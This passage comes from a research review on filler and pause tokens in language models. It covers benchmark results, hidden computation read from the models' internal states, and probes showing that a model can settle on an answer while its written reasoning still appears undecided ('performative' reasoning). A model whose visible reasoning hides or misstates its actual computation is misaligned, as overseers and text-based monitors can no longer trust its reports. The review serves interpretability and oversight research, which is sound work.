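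This fits with hidden calculation, but it's weaker evidence than the retraining experiment. Bharadwaj's puzzles had only seven items, and a model may not need dots for lists that short. The training data also contained serial traces, so the numbers could come from the model's practice at writing them, without the answer depending on the numbers.

### A logical description of the problems where filler should help

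Pfau and colleagues use logic to describe the problems where they expect filler to help. The condition for a "true" answer in 3SUM is

∃xᵢ ∃xⱼ ∃xₖ : xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

where i, j and k are different. The symbol ∃ means "there is". It is a quantifier, as is "for every". Here the three quantifiers are nested, so the problem has a quantifier depth of three.

An attention layer compares positions in pairs, which suits problems of depth two. At greater depth, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of positions. Filler can give each combination its own position. For a problem of depth k with n items, nᵏ filler dots are enough, given suitable position encodings. Pfau and colleagues therefore expect filler to help at depths above two, although it is only a conjecture that a model can't solve such problems without it.

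At depth three, this method would need a million dots for a list of 100 items, though going through pairs cuts that to a few thousand for 3SUM. The description also doesn't cover 2SUM-Transform, which benefits from filler because the key comes late, not because of its depth. Pfau and colleagues leave open how often such parallel problems come up in ordinary language tasks and whether normal text can teach a model to solve them in parallel.

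### Pause tokens in pretraining and fine-tuning

Goyal and colleagues added a pause token to the vocabulary, hoping the extra positions would help with everyday tasks. The model learned the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the bottom layer. In pretraining on web text, they inserted pauses equal to 10% of the sequence length at random places and never trained the model to predict them. In fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

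The table gives their results for a model with one billion parameters. For fine-tuning with pauses, it shows the better of the scores for the two pause lengths, which slightly favours pauses. The last three rows are F1 scores, which give credit for partial matches, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No pauses | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
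| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (factual recall) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
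| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Pauses at both stages raised the score on eight of the nine benchmarks. On SQuAD, the gain was almost 20 points, but pauses in pretraining alone added only two, so most of the gain depended on also having pauses before the answer. The effect may not be general, because a smaller model with 130 million parameters gained nothing on SQuAD. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs.

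Adding pauses only in fine-tuning produced small gains on most benchmarks but lowered scores on GSM8K and Web Questions. Plain dots gave no improvement in a model that had never trained with pauses. Goyal and colleagues suggest that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that fine-tuning doesn't easily undo this bias.

The largest gains from pauses were on finding an answer in a passage and on common-sense questions. Goyal and colleagues speculate that the extra positions let the model spread its attention more finely over a passage, which it can do in parallel. Since pauses add no serial depth, these results do little to explain why writing out a solution helps so much with maths.

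### Later results with pretrained models

More recent work contradicts the finding that pauses need to be part of pretraining. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B, which was pretrained without pauses, with three pauses after every token. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 52.7%, compared with 49.2% after the same fine-tuning without pauses. On GSM8K, after further training on that benchmark, accuracy was 53.2% with pauses and 47.6% without. A version that could output a signal for another pause scored slightly higher, with 54.0% on MMLU and 53.9% on GSM8K.

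Galashov and colleagues think their method worked better because the pauses came after every token rather than at rare, random places. They also used a different token for each consecutive pause. On GSM8K, the model still wrote a chain of thought, with pauses between its tokens, so this gain doesn't count against the content explanation.

In a simpler attempt, the LessWrong post *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* lightly fine-tuned four pretrained models on text in which every token appeared twice. With rare exceptions, the models did not get better at predicting the text, though one of the larger ones improved marginally. The author suspects that the fine-tuning may have been too light or too short.

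Training with pauses may help for reasons other than the extra computation before the answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, argue that pauses can help by changing what a model learns. They trained a small model on one set of number sequences and then on another. When the second stage included pauses, the model learned the new sequences as well as it did without them, but forgot much less about the old ones.

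They then fine-tuned larger models on maths solutions with pauses between the reasoning steps. Average accuracy on five maths tests was 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. More than half of the 6.3-point gain came from one small competition test, so the lower figures are a better guide. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 51.4% without pauses and 53.9% with pauses between steps. With the same number of pauses, it averaged only 50.5% when they came before the solution and 49.7% when they were placed at random. If extra positions were all that mattered, pauses before the solution should also have helped.

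Kim and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in which the model wrote its solutions without pauses. They inserted pauses only when calculating the model's updates. Average accuracy was still 1.3 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 points higher for Qwen3-4B than with standard training. The gains are small, but extra computation while writing the solutions can't explain them.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. A transformer normally uses the same hidden states to predict the next token and to store information for later positions, and these two jobs may compete. The researchers pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with an extra token after every ordinary one. The models made their predictions at the extra tokens, and later positions relied mainly on the ordinary tokens for information.

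For the largest model, this lowered the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the same extra step, but without separating the two jobs, reached 2.410, so the extra step alone accounted for about 70% of the improvement. It accounted for half of the improvement in the smallest model, and for only 37% in the largest model on text from other sources. The extra computation and the separation both seem to matter, in proportions that depend on the model and the test.

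*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) reports that a path-finding model learned faster with more pauses after the prompt. Higher accuracy after a fixed amount of training could therefore come from easier learning, computation at answer time, or both, as in the swapped-trace maze experiments.

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues thought that the large language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. The strongest models can now benefit from it, and Brauer and colleagues found hidden multi-step reasoning over filler in large models that had no special training for it.

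## Filler tokens in large models never trained to use them

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a large model could benefit from filler without being trained to use it. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra word problems, and replaced the chain of thought with a row of ellipses. They started with no filler and added five tokens at a time, up to the length of the longest of the 100 chains of thought they had collected for each question. The filler did not raise accuracy on any task, and long rows lowered it slightly on two.

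Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why chain of thought helps. But written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on only one of their eight tasks, the algebra set AQuA, where it rose from 28% to 43%. Accuracy rose by less than five points on six other tasks and fell on the eighth. The fact that filler tokens didn't help is therefore strong evidence only on AQuA.

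The LessWrong post *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens* describes a follow-up at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models were asked to write something irrelevant before answering, such as the letters of the alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K, and did so again with a slightly different prompt, but gained nothing on number sequences and showed no clear trend on addition or greatest common divisors. One commenter suggested that the strange text had stopped GPT-4 from following habits it learned when OpenAI fine-tuned it as an assistant. Another pointed out that this fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on a calculus exam by nine percentage points. If they were right, the filler helped by changing how GPT-4 responded, not by giving it more computation.

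### Gains in newer models

Brauer and colleagues credit *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) with overturning the view that large models can't use filler without special training. Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. Ellipses and dummy Latin text worked about as well. Older OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gained nothing.

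Repeating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5 to 51.2%. Repetition was generally more reliable than filler, especially for weaker models, although the largest difference was in a strong one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On generated arithmetic problems, it rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with repeats but fell to 31.8% with counting numbers as filler. Repeats contain the question, so they are not strictly filler. They also let the model process the beginning of the problem with the end already in context.

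### Thirteen models

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested the effect on 13 leading models. They told each model to answer immediately and gave it ten demonstrations, each with a question, a row of filler and the correct answer. After the real question, they inserted the same row of filler into the model's reply, followed by "Answer:", so that the model only had to supply a number. The baseline prompt was the same but without the filler. Because the filler was the same for every question, it could not contain information about any particular problem.

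In the arithmetic task, the model had to evaluate nested expressions in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division, but with five to seven operations. In the multiplication task, it had to multiply two four-digit numbers. A third task was to count how many variables a short piece of code assigns a value to, but most of the models already did this almost perfectly, so the comparison leaves it out. Each task had 1,000 problems. These are the percentages of correct answers without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100, which come to about 200 tokens:

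| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, counting | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
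| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B gained little or nothing. With 1,000 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so many of the two- or three-point changes in the table could be due to chance. No open-weight model clearly improved on arithmetic, but several did on multiplication, where most of them started from a much higher score.

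Results for the models marked with asterisks are less reliable because their interfaces don't let a user write the start of the reply. Opus 4.6 had to produce the filler itself, and in about 90% of its outputs it also wrote out reasoning, despite being told not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably easier than average, so the 30-point gain on arithmetic may be largely a selection effect.

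When Opus 4.5 produced its own counting numbers, it wrote reasoning in 61% of its outputs and scored 67.4% on the outputs without reasoning. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, it almost never wrote reasoning and scored only 57–58%.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, the digits of pi, animal names, the word "pause" and random tokens. Almost all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt its performance. Filler made of counting numbers worked best. Random tokens helped the model with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

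Filler affected Qwen3-235B less consistently. All 17 kinds of filler improved its score on counting variables, but none did on arithmetic, where it got only about one problem in nine right. On multiplication, the effect depended on the number of demonstrations in the prompt. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy when there were no demonstrations, but all 17 raised it when there were ten, by an average of 2.1 points. Random numbers and the digits of pi went from being among the most harmful kinds without demonstrations to among the most helpful with them.

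Filler affected the larger Qwen3.5-397B even more. In a version that the researchers ran themselves, the model got 90.6% of the multiplications right with ten demonstrations and no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero. After a list of animals, the model abandoned the short answer format of the demonstrations and wrote very long outputs, so the drop does not simply reflect worse multiplication.

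If only the number of extra positions mattered, the choice of filler would make no difference. The computation explanation can allow for some variation, because each token starts with its own hidden state and some may interfere with the calculation more than others. But it can't easily explain why a model switches to a different kind of output after reading a list of animals, a case in which the filler acted as a harmful cue.

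### Attempts to train the ability

Since Qwen3-235B made so little use of filler tokens, Baherwani and colleagues tried to train it to use them. They first fine-tuned it on filler and answers that Opus 4.5 had produced for arithmetic problems. Its accuracy improved equally with and without filler.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on multiplication and rewarded only correct answers. When the model could choose its own filler, it soon settled on colours, fruits and the NATO spelling alphabet. Accuracy without filler or demonstrations rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. In a larger test after training, the model scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% when the researchers inserted random numbers and 73.3% when it wrote the numbers itself. These differences could be due to chance, so training improved the model's multiplication but gave it no lasting benefit from filler.

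The small models that Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone failed in a similar way. The models learned to use dots only when their training also included parallel written traces. Baherwani and colleagues did not try training on such traces. Nobody has explained how Opus 4.5 came to benefit from filler.

### Does the gain come from extra computation?

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the model might have answered more carefully just because the prompt said the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. Removing that sentence left accuracy at 50.4%, and calling the numbers "distractor tokens" left it at 51.1%. When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the original 45.2%. The benefit therefore came from the filler, not from the description of it.

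The effect of filler position also supports the computation explanation. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so filler can draw on the question only if it comes after it. When Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" after the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication, compared with 71.8% without filler and 73.4% with the same filler before the question. On arithmetic, the scores were 52.5% with filler after the question, 45.8% with none and 44.2% with filler before it. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from filler before the question in two open models, and showed that the answers partly depended on values the models computed at the filler positions.

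But filler can also help when the model can't use it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without demonstrations and blocked attention from the filler positions to all earlier text, so nothing computed at those positions could depend on the question. The model scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting numbers as filler. With attention blocked, it still scored 60.7%, keeping almost all of the gain.

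A second set of runs had a much lower baseline but gave the same result, with accuracy of 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. With ten demonstrations, random numbers raised accuracy from 64.3% to 66.4%, and to 68.4% when the researchers blocked the numbers from attending to the earlier text.

In these cases, the filler must have helped in another way. It may have changed how the answer position divides its attention, or the greater distance between question and answer may have mattered. All these tests used one model with small gains, so they don't show that the larger gains of Opus 4.5 have the same cause. Only Anthropic could run the test on that model.

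Baherwani and colleagues studied why filler tokens help on the variable-counting task by comparing animal names, which helped Qwen3-235B a lot, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped it only a little. Fifty animal tokens followed by 50 Fibonacci tokens worked nearly as well as animals alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. They also copied hidden states from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying at layer 50 recovered about half, and copying at layer 70 recovered none.

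Success at the lowest layer is expected, since copying the states there is almost the same as swapping the tokens. The failure at layer 70 is more informative because it suggests that the useful information in the filler had already reached the later positions by that layer.

A simple classifier could also predict the right answer from the average hidden state of the animal tokens. At layer 75 it was right 70% of the time, compared with 56% with no filler and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. Useful information seems to collect at the better filler, although the model may not use everything a classifier can find.

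### Meaningless tokens before the question

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) reported gains from filler placed before the question, where the model could not have used it to process the problem. They inserted a run of slashes between the system prompt (the general instructions) and a maths problem. The models still wrote out their solutions, so the filler added to the chain of thought rather than replacing it. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on MATH-500, 500 competition-style problems, rose from 72.3% to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 41.8% to 42.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

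Their explanation starts from the fact that the attention weights at any position add up to 1. Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.25 to each of four words, and filler then takes up a fifth of the total. Each word now has a weight of 0.2. The filler tokens are all alike, so what they contribute is nearly constant. In the first layer, the new output of attention is therefore roughly

new output = λ · old output + b

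where λ is the share of attention left for the original text (0.8 in this example) and b is the constant contribution of the filler. Shi and colleagues argue that this change spreads out the activations, the numbers inside the feed-forward network, so that fewer of them are close to zero. They found that digits and operators such as plus signs have an unusually large share of near-zero activations, and they suggest that strengthening these helps with maths.

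To test the idea, they pushed some of the near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero without adding any tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.4% to 73.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (75.0% with slashes) and from 43.0% to 45.8% for Llama 3.1 8B (44.9% with slashes). At least some of the benefit of filler may therefore not come from the extra positions.

These effects are small, and the researchers had many settings to choose from. They tried up to 70 tokens and, when comparing kinds of filler, reported the best length for each. Using question marks instead of slashes lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.4% to 69.6%. Placing the tokens at a random point in the input lowered it to 51.2%, and placing them at the very end lowered it to zero because the model kept repeating them. Some of the larger gains were on AIME 2024, where one extra correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 percentage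 points.

This explanation also can't easily account for the results with Opus 4.5, which gained much more from filler after the question than from filler before it. Filler may help a model write a long solution for different reasons than it helps a model answer immediately.

### Smaller models and multiple-choice questions

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without any demonstrations. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 copies of a familiar token, such as a space, a full stop or a line break. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the science test ARC, the smallest model gained the most, by up to 12.4 points. These are some of the scores with spaces as filler:

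| Model and test | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | 1,024 spaces | 2,048 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ARC | 42.7 | 53.0 | 52.9 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.0 | 57.0 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 65.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MMLU | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 45.9 |

Very long filler made accuracy collapse, in some cases to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Jang and colleagues think such long repeats were too rare in the training data for the models to handle. Filler also hurt performance when it came after the word "Answer:", because the model then tended to predict more filler.

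Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit most because they have the least capacity of their own. Greenblatt instead found that weak models gain nothing and strong ones gain several points. The scoring may explain the difference. Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters, so filler could raise the score by correcting a bias towards one letter, without improving the reasoning. They did not test for this.

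Jang and colleagues also looked at where the filler positions attended. In one medical question, which Gemma 3 4B got right only with filler, some of these positions attended to a key word of the question and others, in a later layer, to the correct option. They take this as a sign of meaningful computation. But Qwen3-235B kept its gain in multiplication even when its filler positions could not attend to the question, so attention maps alone can't show that the attention matters.

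Another experiment tracked OLMo 2 13B through training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC. The line breaks began to help slightly only near the end, and after instruction tuning they raised accuracy by about one point.

### Filler compared with a real chain of thought

Greenblatt's results allow a direct comparison on the same problems. Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it answered at once, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler therefore provided about an eighth of the gain from real reasoning:

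(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 13%

The reasoning could be much longer than the filler, but lengthening the filler did not close the gap. Counting to 1,000 gave 51.5%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. Baherwani and colleagues also describe their gains as small compared with those from explicit reasoning on the same tasks.

Filler can help more on some short problems. For example, Brauer and colleagues used filler to raise DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. These problems take only a few steps, which a model with dozens of layers can fit into one pass. Competition maths often needs a longer series of dependent steps, and filler adds no layers to carry them out. Greenblatt notes that the competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and that the results are consistent with filler helping only with the arithmetic.

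## What can be read inside the model while it answers

Accuracy scores show that filler can help a large model, but they don't show what the model computes while processing it. Brauer and colleagues looked for that computation in the hidden states of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Other researchers have used related tools on ordinary reasoning text to find out when a model settles on its answer and whether its written steps match its internal ones.

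### Tungsten plus carbon

One question is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The model has to recall 74 and 6 and answer 80, with only filler between the question and the answer. In a simpler task, it adds a given number to one fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. In a third, it recalls a name and gives one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The fourth task is a system of equations with made-up variable names, where the model has to work out every intermediate value from numbers in the prompt.

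These are the percentages of correct answers without and with filler:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Kimi K2 was given slightly easier equations than DeepSeek V3, so the last row doesn't compare the two models fairly. DeepSeek gained only three points on two facts, but filler changed many more answers than that. When the filler was counting numbers, 135 of the 1,500 questions went from wrong to right, so others must have gone from right to wrong.

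Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason at length, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on equations. Accuracy also rose when the model wrote the filler itself. In the 71% of attempts that followed the required format, accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting numbers. Only 1% of the attempts contained reasoning in words, so such reasoning can't explain the gain.

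### From the question to the filler to the answer

Brauer and colleagues first measured where each position directs its attention, using DeepSeek V3 on the single-fact questions. The position that produces the answer gives 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and demonstrations, with or without filler. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that falls to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13% if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The filler positions give 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers.

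Information could therefore travel from the question to the filler and on to the answer. But attention maps alone can't establish that it does, as the multiplication tests on Qwen3-235B showed. To find out whether DeepSeek's filler is useful, the researchers needed to know what the filler's hidden states contain and whether the answer depends on them.

### Reading 74, 6 and 80

To read the hidden states, the researchers used the logit lens, as Bharadwaj had on a small model. It treats a hidden state from any layer as if it came from the last one:

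p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm rescales it, U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This can work because each layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so a value may already be recognisable before the last layer.

For questions like tungsten plus carbon, Brauer and colleagues checked whether the most likely number token was a value the model needed. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 such questions correctly. On those 244, the first number (74 in the example) ranked first most often at the label "Filler:" just before the dots (78.7% of the time, at layer 50). The second number (6) ranked first most often at one of the dots (57.8%, at layer 51), and the sum (80) did so at the answer position (88.5%, at layer 59, almost at the end of the network).

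The sum is the least surprising of these, since the model is about to output it. The two atomic numbers are better evidence because neither appears in the prompt or the answer. Still, a value can be present in a hidden state without the model using it.

### Moving stored states between problems

As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each position in each layer. It uses them through attention when processing later positions. Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two problems, a donor and a target, then replaced the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's. They left the target's question unchanged.

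For example, the target problem might be carbon plus 62 (68) and the donor problem tungsten plus 62 (136). If the filler positions hold the atomic number and the answer depends on it, the transplant should push the model towards 136. Across 500 such pairs with a hundred dots as filler, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. But the model switched fully to the donor's answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when it had originally got the donor problem right and the target problem wrong.

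So the filler influences the answer but doesn't usually determine it. Most of the transplants probably didn't determine the answer because the answer position can still read the target's question directly.

The results were similar for equations, where the model calculates the hidden value instead of recalling it. The donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the changes therefore only disrupted the original calculation, as inserting almost any other state might. But disruption alone would not move one particular number up by more than 200 places.

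A finer test used pairs of two-fact questions that differed in one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. Transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens had often found the first number moved it up 65, while transplanting the other 41 together moved it up 12. The pattern was much the same for the second number, where 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. The positions identified with the lens were evidently the ones that mattered to the answer.

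### One pass spread over many positions

The hidden states do not show the model finishing one step at one dot and starting the next step from that result at a later dot, as they would if filler worked like a hidden chain of thought. In one system of equations, the variable bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The values in order are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

Brauer and colleagues mapped where such values appeared in DeepSeek V3, averaged over 500 problems in each of three conditions. When the model answered directly, the values appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later values in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer, but across all the dot positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before where the model wrote it.

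Filler computation therefore looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than a written derivation. This fits the theoretical limits on filler, because the dots seem to provide more places to do the same few steps. However, the comparison comes from inspecting averaged maps of a single task, and the researchers don't claim it proves that the two methods use different algorithms. They also don't establish which parts of the model pass the information along.

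### Recovering hidden values without an answer key

To use the maps, the researchers had to know which numbers to look for. Someone checking a model for hidden reasoning usually wouldn't know them, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that needs neither the correct values nor any training.

It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. From each token's probability it subtracts that token's average across many problems, which removes tokens that always score highly, such as formatting. It then adds up the differences across positions and layers and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For one problem, the list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93" and "5", which suggests that the model was adding the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, then predicts the hidden values from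 the list, without access to the question or the answer.

The table shows how often the correct values were among the top two tokens of the right type, and how often they were among Sonnet's top two guesses. It covers only problems the model answered correctly.

| Task and model | Top two tokens | Sonnet's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
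| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Recalled name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Recalled name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The headline range of 82–94% thus depends on the judge's knowledge of some chemistry and geography. When the judge received the list from a different problem, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't simply guessing common answers. But when the researchers replaced both atomic numbers in DeepSeek's lists with random ones, Sonnet still gave both correct numbers 39.2% of the time, presumably by working them out from the element names. Those names are in the question, so finding them in a hidden state doesn't show that the model has retrieved the atomic numbers. On this task, the 35.2% figure is a safer measure of what can be read directly from the hidden states. Equations contain no such clues, and on those problems the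 judge added almost nothing to an already high score.

The method can also help explain mistakes. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum wrong after ten dots, both atomic numbers were among its top two numbers 55.4% of the time, compared with 34.0% when it was right. The correct sum was in the top ten only 15.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% when it was right. The model had apparently retrieved both atomic numbers but failed to add them. On questions about capital cities, the city's name was harder to find after a wrong answer, so in some cases the model had probably failed to retrieve it.

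### Silent steps behind ordinary text

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later, not just as the next token. Brauer and colleagues tried a version of it on DeepSeek V3 and found the hidden numbers at the same positions and layers as before, with nearly the same accuracy.

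In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although Claude wrote only about the painting. A model can therefore do a calculation while writing meaningful but unrelated text, just as it can while writing dots.

In another prompt, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This swap was cleaner than most of the filler transplants, and it shows that a model can use an intermediate result it never writes down.

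### Answers that appear before the text reveals them

When a model writes out its reasoning, its hidden states may contain the final answer well before the text does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

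They compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice partway through a trace. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that choice from the model's hidden states. It combined the states from all positions so far, because probes that read one position at a time did little better than chance. The second was to stop the trace and make the model answer. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and gave the answer the model had settled on, if any.

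On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace, where zero means they rose together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA-Diamond questions was much weaker than for R1.

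Reasoning is called performative when a model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned one option over 90% probability before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

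The rest of the trace can still matter after the probe detects an early answer. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted version 2 of the language. R1 then wrote that the question was about version 3, and both the trace and the probe changed to a different answer. Nobody could have known from the probe's earlier confidence alone that the remaining text would matter.

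When a trace changes direction, as in a reconsideration or sudden realisation, the model might really be uncertain. Boppana and colleagues say that these moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but their counts for R1 on MMLU show a smaller difference, with 0.020 per step when the probe stayed above 90% throughout and 0.045 otherwise. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to come after a shift in the probe, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one, and these results changed with the analysis settings.

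### The point where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied questions that a model could not answer correctly without a trace. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence pᵢ in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is greatest

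In OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. After that jump, confidence stayed high and the answer rarely changed. Depending on the test, Google's Gemma 4 26B reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

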